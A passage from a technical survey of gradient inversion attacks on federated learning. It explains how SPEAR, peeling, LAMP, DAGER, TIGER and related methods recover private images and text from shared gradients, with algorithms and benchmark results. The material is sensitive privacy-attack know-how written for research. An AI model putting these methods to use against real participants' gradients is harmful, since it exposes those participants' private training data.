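| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | (0.6, −0.3) | 0 | −1.8 |
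| 4 | 0 | 0.2 | (0, 0.6) | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0 |

The attacker picks a neuron, finds the combination of the two entries in its row that equals zero, and applies that combination to every row. For neuron 1, this is the first entry plus twice the second. Neuron 3's row then becomes zero as well, which would be unlikely unless the combination had cancelled the first example. The remaining numbers are six times the second example's derivatives. For neuron 5, which both examples switch on, the combination makes no other row zero, so the attacker discards it. Starting from neuron 2 leads to the first example's derivatives. The attacker then uses the bias gradients to fix the scale of each column and solves linear equations to get the inputs.

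With $B$ examples, the attacker first compresses $G$ to $B$ columns, then repeatedly picks $B - 1$ neurons. A pick is useful only if some example activates none of them, which happens with probability about $B/2^{B-1}$. For 25 examples that is roughly one pick in 670,000, which a graphics card can handle, but for 100 examples the search is infeasible. SPEAR exactly recovered ImageNet batches of up to about 25 images, in around a minute each, on fully connected networks with up to 2,000 neurons per layer and up to nine layers.

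Random picks sometimes produce false candidates. The attacker chooses among them by computing the inputs that each set of candidates implies and checking which neurons those inputs would switch on. Inputs from the right set switch on exactly the neurons whose derivatives are not zero, so the attacker can also confirm the answer without the original images.

*SPEAR++* replaces the random picks with a search. It looks for a direction $q$ of length 1 that minimises the sum of the absolute values of $Lq$, since that sum tends to be smallest when many entries are zero. The search is still non-convex, but it has only $B$ unknowns and the attack can run it from a million random starting points. On CIFAR-10 and fully connected networks with three hidden layers, the share of batches recovered almost exactly (above 90 dB) depended on the width:

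| Neurons per layer | Batch size | Batches recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 95% |
| 200 | 30 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 65 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 150 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 210 | 7% |

When the layer has too few neurons for the batch, the search finds more directions that look sparse but match no example. Neither attack works on a layer whose derivatives contain no exact zeros, such as a sigmoid layer that follows another sigmoid layer.

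### Peeling

When only one example activates a neuron, an attacker can recover that example by dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, observed that such neurons can also help recover the rest of the batch. In the table above, neuron 1 gives the first input, (2, −1). The attacker runs this input through a copy of the model and finds that it contributed (0.4, −0.2) to neuron 5's weight gradient and 0.2 to its bias gradient. Subtracting these contributions leaves (0, 0.3) and 0.1, and dividing the first by the second gives the second input, (0, 3), without using neurons 2 and 4. The method borrows from error-correcting codes, where a decoder recovers one piece of a message, subtracts it from the remaining sums, and repeats.

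A wrong subtraction would corrupt every later step, so the attack checks each candidate first. It runs the candidate through the model with every possible label and compares the predicted bias gradients with the observed ones. A mixture of several examples doesn't match for any label. A genuine example matches for its true label, so the attack recovers the label along with the image.

The process starts with neurons that respond to a single example in the batch. Real images have much in common, so their average largely determines how a neuron responds. A neuron whose weights point away from the average image is off for most of the batch and on only for unusual images, so the process recovers those images first. If each neuron were instead on for a random half of a large batch, neurons that respond to a single example would be too rare to start the process. In one batch of 256 images, the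 process recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 images in successive rounds, 61 in all, and then stalled.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi report that an honest-but-curious attacker recovers 94–100% of ImageNet batches of up to 128 images. The percentage is the average share of images recovered. It fell sharply for larger batches and varied between datasets:

| Dataset | 64 examples | 128 examples | 256 examples |
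|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| SVHN | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS (phone sensor readings) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

All of these results come from a two-layer fully connected network with random weights and zero biases. Its first layer takes the raw pixels and has 1,000 ReLU neurons, and its second layer produces the class scores. The participant sent one exact gradient in double precision. The abstract mentions an "honestly trained network", but the tests of the honest-but-curious attacker used untrained ones. The method allows any layers after the first, but Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested only this network, and they leave convolutional first layers and federated averaging to future work. The high ImageNet figure is therefore not evidence about the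 convolutional networks normally trained on ImageNet. A server that alters the model faces a much easier problem, because it can choose weights and biases that make each neuron respond to few examples, as Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *ARES*.

### Adding the algebra to gradient matching

An attacker can also use the algebra to narrow an ordinary search, as Bouros and Liavas did with the ratios that fail to isolate an input. When a neuron mixes several examples, dividing its row of the weight gradient by its bias gradient gives a weighted sum of the inputs, with coefficients that add up to 1. For two inputs, every such ratio lies on the straight line through them. For example, the ratios (1.33, 0.33) and (4, −5) both lie on the line through the inputs (2, −1) and (0, 3). Two different ratios determine the line, but not where the inputs are on it.

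With $B$ examples, the ratios span an affine subspace, a flat surface of $B - 1$ dimensions. Before the division, the rows span a linear subspace, which has $B$ dimensions and passes through the origin. In the two-pixel example, the linear subspace is the whole plane, so the attacker learns nothing from it. But for a real image, either subspace excludes almost every possible picture.

Bouros and Liavas keep the cosine distance and total variation terms used by Geiping and colleagues and add the subspace in two ways. The hard version searches only inside the subspace, so the unknowns are coordinates within it rather than pixels. The soft version searches over pixels and penalises the squared distance from the subspace. Both versions also penalise candidates whose activations lie outside the subspaces of later fully connected layers.

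They tested these attacks on networks with two hidden layers of 512 units, trained for 20 epochs. The table gives LPIPS for batches of 64 Tiny-ImageNet images, with unknown labels:

| Attack | ReLU | Leaky ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine attack | 0.703 | 0.329 |
| Cocktail Party Attack | 0.230 | 0.229 |
| Soft linear | 0.682 | 0.068 |
| Soft affine | 0.563 | 0.067 |
| Hard affine | 0.597 | 0.087 |

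With leaky ReLU, the constraints cut the cosine attack's error by about three quarters or more. With ReLU, at most ten neurons in the second hidden layer were active, which was too few to estimate that layer's subspace, and the Cocktail Party Attack did much better than this method. Too many of the zeros that SPEAR depends on therefore make this method less accurate.

The constrained searches can still get stuck, and they sometimes return the same image twice. Overestimating the batch size helps because it leaves room for duplicates. For a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images, assuming a batch size of 32 lowered the soft affine version's LPIPS from 0.161 to 0.034, counting only the best 16 reconstructions.

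On VGG-16, Bouros and Liavas measured the cosine similarity between the recovered and true activations entering the first fully connected layer. With 128 images and unknown labels, the Cocktail Party Attack scored 0.933 and the hard linear version 0.676. When the attacker knew the labels, the hard linear version rose to 0.982, while the Cocktail Party Attack stayed at 0.933 because it doesn't use labels. With 32 images and heavy noise in the gradient, the soft versions recovered the activations better than the Cocktail Party Attack, and the gap closed as the noise decreased.

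## Transformers and text

Factoring a layer's gradient gives an attacker a space that contains the inputs, but finding them within it takes extra knowledge. With text, the vocabulary can supply that knowledge, because a language model accepts only tokens from a fixed list and an attacker can test each one. The first attacks on text did not use the vocabulary this way and instead ran the same search as DLG.

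### From words to vectors

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from its vocabulary. BERT, a widely used model from 2018, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. The model replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of learned numbers (768 in the standard version of BERT). Many models then add a position embedding, which depends only on where the token stands in the text. The vectors pass through a stack of transformer blocks, where attention layers update each token's vector using the vectors of other tokens.

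An attacker can't change a word by a small amount, so gradient matching searches over embeddings and then replaces each one with the nearest entry in the vocabulary. Small errors matter more here than in images, because a slightly wrong embedding can be replaced with the wrong word. The word order is also uncertain, because the same words in a different order produce almost the same gradient if the position embeddings have little influence on it.

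If participants train the embedding layer too, its gradient reveals which words the text contains, much like the word lists McMahan and colleagues warned about. Zhu and colleagues point out that it does not reveal the order of the words. The later attacks described below do not use that gradient.

Zhu and colleagues demonstrated DLG on three sentences from a conference website, using a randomly initialized BERT and a masked-word prediction task. After 30 iterations all three sentences were readable, and the final text had only a few wrong tokens.

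DLG did not scale to larger language models or batches, for several reasons. Gradient descent moves embeddings gradually, so it can't swap two words. DLG also has to find the labels, and when the task is to predict words, each label can be any token in the vocabulary. Larger batches slow the search, as they do with images. Finally, DLG's squared distance works poorly on the gradients that pretrained weights produce.

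Researchers score recovered text with ROUGE, which measures its overlap with the original on a scale from 0 to 100. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. If the original is "the weather is nice today" and the attacker recovers "nice weather is the today", ROUGE-1 is 100 because all five words match. ROUGE-2 is 25 because only one of the four pairs, "weather is", matches.

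### TAG

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *TAG*, observed that most gradient entries in a pretrained transformer are close to zero and a few are large. Suppose one entry is off by 1 and a hundred others are off by 0.01 each. The hundred small errors make up 1% of the squared distance but half of the sum of absolute differences. TAG therefore adds absolute differences to the distance in each layer $l$:

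$$\sum_l \Big( \|g_l(x) - g^*_l\|_2 + \alpha_l\, \|g_l(x) - g^*_l\|_1 \Big)$$

The weight $\alpha_l$ falls from the first layer to the last because the first layers are closest to the text. For image networks, Xu and colleagues found that weights that rise from the first layer to the last work best.

Deng and colleagues tested TAG on single sentences from CoLA (example sentences from linguistics books), SST-2 (film reviews) and RTE (news and Wikipedia passages of 50 to 100 words). Averaged over the three datasets, ROUGE-1 was 27.1 on a four-layer TinyBERT, 42.0 on the standard 12-layer BERT and 48.7 on the 24-layer version. ROUGE-2 was only 3.1, 7.8 and 15.0, so TAG recovered many of the words but rarely their order. The deeper models leaked more, but they also have longer embeddings, which may explain the difference.

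Long passages were harder to recover. On a six-layer TinyBERT with random weights, ROUGE-1 was 30.8 for CoLA sentences of about ten words and 13.4 for RTE passages of about fifty. Replacing the vocabulary of 30,522 tokens with one of 21,128 raised the CoLA score to 54.9. *Decepticons* (2022) attributes this weakness to the search for labels, which becomes less certain as the vocabulary grows. But the smaller vocabulary came from a Chinese version of BERT, which may split English sentences differently, so vocabulary size may not be the only cause.

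### LAMP

Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2022), in *LAMP*, tackled word order directly. Their attack alternates between two kinds of step:

1. The attacker draws 500 random sets of embeddings, keeps the one with the best gradient match, and then does the same with 500 reorderings of it.
2. In the continuous step, the attacker runs 75 iterations of gradient matching. A penalty keeps the average length of the embeddings close to that of real ones, because they otherwise grow steadily.
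3. In the discrete step, the attacker tries 200 random rearrangements, such as swapping two tokens or moving a phrase. GPT-2, a language model, scores how natural each version is. The attacker keeps a version if it improves the sum of the gradient distance and this score.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for up to 2,000 iterations of gradient matching, and the attacker replaces each embedding with the nearest token.

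For example, "nice weather is" and "weather is nice" may match the gradient about equally well, but GPT-2 gives the second a much better score.

The table gives ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores on the standard pretrained BERT, for one sentence and for batches of four. The Rotten Tomatoes film reviews have 14 to 27 words, and most of the CoLA sentences used here have 5 to 9. The attacker knows the labels and the length of each sentence.

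| Attack | CoLA, 1 | CoLA, 4 | Rotten Tomatoes, 1 | Rotten Tomatoes, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLG | 59.3 / 7.7 | 37.6 / 1.7 | 38.6 / 1.4 | 21.2 / 0.5 |
| TAG | 78.9 / 10.2 | 56.2 / 6.7 | 60.3 / 3.5 | 32.3 / 1.4 |
| LAMP with cosine distance | 89.6 / 51.9 | 55.2 / 14.5 | 64.7 / 16.3 | 25.7 / 1.8 |
| LAMP with TAG's distance | 87.5 / 47.5 | 66.2 / 21.8 | 51.4 / 10.2 | 35.1 / 4.2 |

LAMP's advantage is mostly in ROUGE-2. Without GPT-2's score, its ROUGE-2 on single CoLA sentences fell from 51.9 to 26.6, slightly below the 29.6 it reached without rearranging words. Gradient distance was evidently a poor basis for choosing word order, so the attack needed GPT-2's score.

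The cosine distance helped for the same reason as with images. When Balunović and colleagues trained BERT for two epochs on the CoLA task before attacking it, the attack's ROUGE-1 score fell from 89.6 to 85.8 with the cosine distance and from 87.5 to 40.3 with TAG's distance.

### DAGER

Attention layers multiply each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. These are ordinary linear layers, so their gradients factor like that of a fully connected layer. For the query matrix $W_Q$,

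$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_Q} = Z^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Q}$$

where $Z$ has one row for every token in the batch and $Q$ holds the queries. Each column of the gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the token vectors. Let $d$ be the length of a token vector. If the whole batch has fewer than $d$ tokens and $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial Q$ has full rank, the columns span exactly the same space as the token vectors.

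*DAGER* (2024) uses this to test whether a given token was in the text. Suppose the text consists of two tokens with vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). In every weighted sum of these vectors, the third entry equals the sum of the first two. This isn't true of (1, 1, 1), so a token with that vector was not in the text. In general, a vector unrelated to the text has almost no chance of being a weighted sum of the text's vectors.

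For a decoder, a model in which each token's vector depends only on the tokens before it, the attack works as follows.

1. The attacker computes the space spanned by the query gradient of the first attention layer.
2. The attacker takes every token in the vocabulary at every position, computes its embedding, and keeps those whose distance from the space is below 0.00001.
3. To find the first words, the attacker passes each surviving first token through the first transformer block and checks whether the result lies in the space of the second attention layer's gradient.
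4. The attacker extends each confirmed beginning by one token at a time, keeps the extensions that pass the second test, and stops when none do.

On GPT-2 with 32 sentences (391 tokens), the first test cut about 50,000 possible opening tokens to fewer than 300, and the second left exactly the 32 correct ones. The attacker needs no labels, sentence lengths or separate language model. The attack never differentiates a gradient, so the kinks in ReLU do not affect it. It reached a ROUGE-1 of 100 on a GPT-2 with ReLU units and batches of 16.

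The limit is the number of tokens. GPT-2 has 768 entries per vector and LLaMA-2 7B, a larger model, has 4,096. The table gives ROUGE-1 averaged over 100 batches:

| Model and dataset | 16 sentences | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, CoLA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 30.3 |
| GPT-2, Rotten Tomatoes | 100 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, CoLA | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, Rotten Tomatoes | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

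GPT-2 reaches its limit at 64 sentences of 12 tokens or 32 sentences of 24, so the longer reviews fail at a smaller batch size. LLaMA-2 reaches its limit only at 128 sentences of 32 tokens. The same limit applies to a single long document. DAGER recovered court texts of 512 tokens from GPT-2 perfectly, while LAMP had a ROUGE-1 of 10.1. A document of 768 tokens or more would fill the whole space, and every candidate would pass.

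Federated averaging does little to stop this attack. The embeddings that enter the first attention layer don't depend on the weights that training changes, so the gradients from all the local steps, and their sum, lie in the same space. After 10 epochs on 16 reviews in batches of four, ROUGE-1 on GPT-2 was still 95.4. It fell to 84.2 when the learning rate was five times as high, because the test on the second layer assumes the weights have barely changed.

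Encoders such as BERT are harder to attack because each token's vector depends on the whole sentence, so the attacker has to test complete sentences instead of confirming a beginning and extending it. Eight candidates at each of ten positions give about a billion possible sentences. DAGER tests at most 10 million combinations, and its ROUGE-1 on Rotten Tomatoes fell from 100 for a single review to 66.8 for batches of four and 37.1 for batches of eight.

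### Why the test doesn't carry over to images

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and treats each patch as a token. The attention gradients have the same low rank, so the true patches also lie in a space the attacker can compute. But the attacker cannot test every possible patch, because a 16 × 16 colour patch has 768 values, and with 256 levels each there are more than $10^{1800}$ possibilities. Mixtures of the true patches can also pass the test, whereas a mixture of two words is almost never a word.

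Other parts of a vision transformer leak more directly. One linear layer turns every patch into an embedding, and the model then adds a position embedding. The gradient of the patch layer is again a product $G = DX$, where each row of $X$ is a patch and each column of $D$ is the error passed back to one position. In the earlier batch attacks the attacker had to work out $D$. Here the gradients of the position embeddings are the columns of $D$, because a position embedding has the same derivative as the patch embedding it is added to. For a single image, the attacker only has to solve linear equations to recover the patches, provided that the participant trains both layers and the errors at different positions are linearly independent.

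In a batch, all images share the same position embeddings, so the attacker sees only the sum of their errors and the method fails. APRIL, a 2022 attack on transformers, recovers inputs exactly under similar conditions. According to Balunović and colleagues, it needs trainable position embeddings and a batch size of one, so it is easy to defend against. GradViT, also from 2022, returned to gradient matching and added several penalties. Valadi and colleagues' search failed on ViT-B/16, but this is therefore weak evidence that the gradient didn't contain enough information to recover the image.

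### Low-rank adapters

Few participants have the resources to train all of a large model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each large weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, so that the layer uses $W_0 + AB$. If $W_0$ is $d \times d$, then $A$ is $d \times r$ and $B$ is $r \times d$, where the rank $r$ is usually much smaller than $d$. The participant shares only the gradients of $A$ and $B$.

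The gradient of $A$ still consists of weighted sums of token vectors, but it has only $r$ columns, so DAGER requires fewer than $r$ tokens instead of fewer than $d$. On LLaMA-3.1 8B, with rank 256 and batches of four reviews, its ROUGE-1 was 94.8. Rank 16 would limit a batch to 15 tokens, about one short sentence. Training usually starts with $B$ at zero, which makes the gradient of $A$ zero at first, so *DAGER* attacked the model after three epochs.

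Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, attack a different design, in which participants train small two-layer networks inserted after the embedding layer and inside the transformer blocks. The attacker uses the gradient of the first inserted network to identify which vocabulary entries the text contains, then assembles them into sentences, checking candidates against the gradients of the later networks and discarding unlikely ones with a language model. Chen and colleagues report ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 above 99 for batches of up to 128 on models including GPT-2 Large and Qwen2.5-7B. They note that the attack would not directly apply to other methods that train only a small number of parameters.

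The results are different for images. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* attacks ViT-Small, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and adapted with LoRA. The participant does not train the position embeddings, so the attacker does not get the gradients that would show where each patch belongs. Reconstructions often contained the right patches in the wrong places, even when the attack used a generator as a prior.

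To restore the missing information, the server adds trainable position embeddings to every later transformer block before training starts. The table gives PSNR for GIAS, the generator attack of Jeon and colleagues, with and without this change:

| Images | Batch size | Standard ViT-Small | With added position embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 15.77 dB | 25.91 dB |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 12.10 dB | 20.97 dB |
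| CelebA (faces) | 1 | 11.71 dB | 19.54 dB |
| Stanford Cars | 1 | 9.04 dB | 20.78 dB |

The gain was about as large at rank 16 on CIFAR-10, but it shrank at batch sizes of 16 and 32. With 16 images and several local steps, the change raised PSNR only from about 11 to 13 dB.

*Breaking the Privacy Promise* classes this server as honest-but-curious because participants know the architecture and because the extra embeddings also improve the model slightly. The server does not meet Geiping and colleagues' definition of the term, since it chose the architecture to suit the attack. The third column shows the scores for an attacker who leaves the model unchanged, and most are close to or below the score of a flat grey square.

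### Noise and current language models

DAGER's test depends on small distances, so noise in the gradient can make the true tokens fail. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the test with a search. The attacker adjusts a token's embedding until the vectors it produces in the first 15 layers lie as close as possible to the spaces given by those layers' gradients. For a decoder, the attacker searches for one token at a time, starting from 500 random points. Each search is still non-convex, but it has only as many unknowns as one embedding has entries.

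The attack on Gemma-3-4B, a decoder from Google, used sequences of 16 tokens. The table gives ROUGE-1 for different amounts of Gaussian noise added to every gradient entry. In a separate test, the model's accuracy hardly changed until the standard deviation of the noise exceeded 0.01.

| Noise (standard deviation) | DAGER, 1 sequence | TIGER, 1 sequence | DAGER, 8 sequences | TIGER, 8 sequences |
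|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7 | 98.8 | 85.8 | 92.2 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 97.4 | 0 | 83.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 94.1 | 0 | 27.8 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 71.1 | 0 | 19.4 |

The zeros probably overstate DAGER's weakness. A version that averages the distance over several layers scored 74.0 on single reviews with GPT-2 at the lowest noise level, and 20.7 at a noise level of 0.0001. Kalikman and colleagues also found that DAGER recovered nothing from gradients rounded to 16 bits, while *DAGER* reports scores above 99 for LLaMA-3.1 8B at 16-bit precision. The two experiments used different models and tolerances, so the result may depend on how the attacker sets the thresholds.

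LAMP did not work on Gemma-3-4B. In next-word prediction, the labels are the text itself shifted by one position, so an attacker can't know them. A version of LAMP that didn't use labels scored zero even on one sequence. On EmbeddingGemma-300M, an encoder, LAMP scored 9.8 on single sequences of 16 tokens and TIGER scored 90.8. With 16 sequences, TIGER still scored 60.3, but noise of 0.00001 cut its score to 22.3, about the same as LAMP.

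Honest-but-curious attacks therefore work on recent open language models, at least for small amounts of text. DAGER recovered single film reviews almost perfectly from LLaMA-3 70B, the largest model in these tests. That model's vectors have 8,192 entries, so a batch of eight documents of 1,024 tokens would reach the limit. Kalikman and colleagues tested at most 128 tokens per batch on the decoder and 256 on the encoder, and gave the attacker the batch size and sequence lengths.

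Computing time is another limit. DAGER took about five hours per batch of 128 reviews on LLaMA-2 7B, and *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) also lists the computation its search needs on larger batches as a weakness. *SOMP* (2026) avoids an exhaustive search over tokens and reports that it improves most on earlier text attacks when sequences are long and batches are large.

Kalikman and colleagues did not test TIGER against secure aggregation, compression, gradient masking or different ways of clipping. Secure aggregation may matter most, because adding up many participants' gradients also adds up their tokens, and with enough participants the total would exceed the limit for any of these models.

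## How far reconstruction succeeds on modern vision networks

Images have no vocabulary from which an attacker could test candidates, so most attacks on vision networks still search for an image whose gradient matches the one the attacker has. Valadi and colleagues tested that search on current networks. They gave the attacker almost every advantage except a tampered model or a trained image generator, so that any failure would be informative. In the main test, the attacker knew the label and had the exact gradient of one image after one training step. They also switched off dropout, which randomly disables units during training. Other researchers had already shown that an attacker can work out which units dropout disabled if the batch has fewer than four images.

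### ImageNet classifiers

The attack uses the cosine distance and total variation terms of Geiping and colleagues. Like GradInversion, it also penalizes candidates whose activation means and variances differ from reference values. The attacker computes these values separately for several batches of other images and keeps the batch that gives the best reconstruction.

Valadi and colleagues drew five ImageNet photographs at random and kept the one that leaked most from Swin-T, the most vulnerable network in their preliminary runs. They attacked each network 30 times on that photograph, starting from different noise each time, while an automated search tuned the learning rate and penalty strengths. The tuning relied mainly on SSIM, which requires the original image, so a real attacker would probably do worse. Choosing the photograph this way may also have exaggerated how vulnerable Swin-T is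 compared with the other networks.

All five networks were trained on ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels. ViT-B/16 is a standard vision transformer. Swin-T is a transformer that computes attention within small windows, and SwinV2-T is its successor. ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers, and MaxViT-T combines convolution with attention.

| Network | SSIM | What the reconstruction shows |
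|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 0.387 | Coarse structure and the distribution of colours |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.343 | Weak traces of overall colour, no objects |
| SwinV2-T | 0.338 | Weak traces of overall colour, no objects |
| MaxViT-T | 0.214 | Almost entirely noise |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.017 | Almost entirely noise |

Only Swin-T leaked anything recognisable, yet its SSIM is just 0.044 higher than ConvNeXt-T's. An image also scores higher on SSIM if it has roughly the right colours in roughly the right places, so Valadi and colleagues judged the reconstructions by eye as well. The comparison uses only one photograph per network, so the order of the middle rows means little.

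Adding a second image to the batch cut Swin-T's SSIM to 0.108 and left the reconstruction almost entirely noise. GradInversion recovered recognisable photographs from much larger batches on ResNet-50, so this is not a general limit on gradient matching. However, GradInversion mostly used the exact statistics of the private batch.

### Normalisation in training and inference mode

The clearest architectural contrast is between the standard ResNet-18 and a pre-activation version of the same depth and width, which normalises before each convolution instead of after it. Valadi and colleagues attacked both networks in training mode, using batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images, and recovered recognisable content only from the pre-activation version.

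They also compared three sources of reference statistics. Many earlier attacks used the stored averages that the participant returns after training, but these are a poor guide to the batch because nine tenths of each average is the value the server sent out. Valadi and colleagues instead calculated the batch's exact statistics from the change in those averages. If participants don't return their averages, the attacker can use other images, as in the ImageNet test.

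| Reference statistics | SSIM, pre-activation | SSIM, standard |
|---|---|---|
| Stored averages after the update | 0.030 | 0.013 |
| Averages from other images | 0.040 | 0.024 |
| Exact statistics of the batch | 0.054 | 0.041 |

These scores show that SSIM is a poor measure of leakage. The best pre-activation result, which counts as a success, scored 0.054, half the score of Swin-T's failed reconstruction from a batch of two. Reconstructions from the standard network with exact statistics had no meaningful content, yet they scored higher than those from the pre-activation network with stored averages.

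#### Why training mode is harder

In inference mode, the normalisation layer uses stored statistics, so each activation affects only its own output, whereas in training mode an error in one part of the candidate image affects the whole channel.

Suppose a filter produces 3, 1, 3 and 1 at four positions in the private image. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the normalised values are 1, −1, 1 and −1. For a candidate image, the filter produces 7, 1, 3 and 1, so only the first value is wrong. These values have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 2.45, so they normalise to 1.63, −0.82, 0 and −0.82, all of which are wrong. With a stored mean of 2 and a stored standard deviation of 1, they would normalise to 5, −1, 1 and −1, and only the first would be wrong.

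The errors passed back through a batch normalization layer depend on the same mean and standard deviation as its outputs, so the gradients of earlier layers also mix positions. A search that starts from noise begins with the wrong statistics in every channel, and it can't correct one part of the image without changing the match elsewhere. Inference mode removes this dependence, which fits the finding that the standard ResNet-18 leaked in that mode.

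Training mode can also remove information. If the filter's outputs were 6, 2, 6 and 2, the normalised values would again be 1, −1, 1 and −1. So in a network that normalises straight after its first filters, doubling every input value of a single image leaves the loss unchanged, whatever the weights are. The gradient is also unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An attacker therefore can't recover the image's contrast from the gradient, but an image with the wrong contrast still shows the same content, so this alone doesn't protect it. Knowing the batch's exact mean and variance would restore the contrast, which may partly explain why those statistics raised the scores above.

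Valadi and colleagues suggest that normalisation hinders inversion when it depends on the current input and helps when it only multiplies and adds constants. Two of their own results don't fit this rule. Swin-T uses layer normalisation, which computes its statistics from the current input in both modes, yet it leaked more than any other ImageNet network they tested. RetinaNet resisted inversion even with fixed statistics. The position of the normalisation layers may also matter. SwinV2-T normalises after each block's main operation and Swin-T before it, a difference much like that between the two versions of ResNet-18. But SwinV2-T also computes attention differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

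### Object detectors

The same group also attacked three object detectors, which find and label several objects in a photograph. RetinaNet and YOLOv8-nano are convolutional, and DETR is a transformer with a convolutional front end. The attacker knew the label and position of every object.

To see why attacks failed, Valadi and colleagues again compared each step along the path from noise to the true image with ten random steps of the same length. The table gives the share of comparisons in which at least one random step lowered the matching distance more than the step toward the true image. If the true direction were no better than a random one, this share would be about 10/11, or 0.91.

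| Detector | Training mode | Inference mode | Reconstruction in inference mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-nano | 0.97 | 0.00 | Faint but visible structure |
| RetinaNet | 0.88 | 0.68 | None |
| DETR | 0.91 | 0.91 | None |

In training mode, the objective provided essentially no information about where the true image was, and all three attacks failed. RetinaNet in inference mode is an intermediate case, because the direction toward the true image stands out only over roughly the last 30% of the path. A search that started in that stretch might succeed, but one that starts from noise has little chance of reaching it.

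The attack's one success, on YOLOv8-nano, required several simplifications. The model had random weights and processed one image at a time, and the participant trained it in inference mode, which isn't how people train this model. RetinaNet and DETR normally train with fixed normalisation statistics, so inference mode is realistic for them, but the attack failed on both.

This check takes about 4,000 passes through the network, far fewer than a full attack, but it doesn't work on ImageNet-size images. At 224 × 224 pixels, the true direction did better than every random step for all the networks, including those that resisted the attack.

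### Starting the search near the answer

In one test, Valadi and colleagues started their search from a noisy copy of the true image. No real attacker has such a good starting point, so the test also puts an upper limit on how much a prior could help.

The attack was run on versions of the networks adapted to 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 images. Ordinary ImageNet networks shrink the image in their first layers, which would destroy most of the detail in such a small picture, so the adapted versions shrink it less. Only Swin-T and SwinV2-T gave accurate reconstructions from every starting point. On MaxViT-T, for example, LPIPS (lower is better) rose from 0.014 with the most informative starting point to 0.131 with the least informative.

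SwinV2-T resisted reconstruction at ImageNet size but not at CIFAR-10 size, so results on small images don't reliably predict results on large ones. The ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many pixel values to recover, and the first layers also differ, so the experiment can't separate the effects of image size and architecture. Likewise, the noisy-start results for ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T and ConvNeXt-T come from the adapted networks and may not apply to the ImageNet versions.

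The random-step check gives different results across the resistant networks. One of the random steps beat the true direction 76% of the time on MaxViT-T, but only 9% of the time on ViT-B/16 and 1% on ConvNeXt-T. The attack still fails on ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, perhaps because the search doesn't have to follow the straight path and may take a steeper route that leads somewhere else.

### Does a failed search mean the information is gone?

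Valadi and colleagues interpret these failures as evidence that the gradient doesn't contain the image in a form that matching can extract. They conclude that the information in the gradient limits inversion more than optimisation does, though they note that the noisy-start test alone doesn't establish this. Their best argument is that the failures persisted across 30 runs and extensive tuning, whereas on Swin-T recognisable structure appeared within the first few iterations and stayed there. If unlucky starting noise were the cause, at least an occasional run would have succeeded.

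But 30 runs of one method share that method's weaknesses. On the one-ReLU network, for example, the gradient determines the input, but a search from a negative guess never moves because the objective gives it no direction. Bad conditioning could also explain the noisy-start result, even if only one image matches the gradient exactly.

The final matching distance can help separate these explanations, because the true image has a distance of zero. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this reasoning in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, where they ran iDLG on single images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 using a ReLU network with three hidden layers. The distance settled between 0.15 and 0.2 and the PSNR at about 10 or 11 dB, so the reconstructed images were very noisy. Fan and colleagues argue that a distance of 0.15 is not a match, even though it amounts to a difference of only about 0.0001 per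 gradient entry, and that researchers have mistaken unfinished searches for proof that many images share a gradient. Their example shows that this mistake is possible, but the network is small, so it doesn't show that the mistake explains the failures on ViT-B/16.

We can test the inference directly by running a different kind of attack on a network where the cosine attack fails. Ren and Zhang (2026) did this while testing a defence in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*. They attacked a ResNet-18 with batches of 16 images and one local training step. The table gives SSIM without any defence. DGGI uses a diffusion model as its prior, and CI-Net uses an untrained generator.

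| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Chest X-rays | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLG | 0.375 | 0.173 | 0.109 |
| Cosine attack | 0.470 | 0.333 | 0.096 |
| DGGI | 0.502 | 0.757 | 0.390 |
| CI-Net | 0.987 | 0.951 | 0.653 |

On ImageNet the cosine attack had an SSIM of 0.096, about as low as the score for Swin-T with a batch of two. CI-Net, which uses an untrained generator, scored 0.653 in the same setting, so the gradient contained much of the image, although someone who had run only the cosine attack could easily have concluded otherwise. SSIM is a weak measure, but overall colour is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

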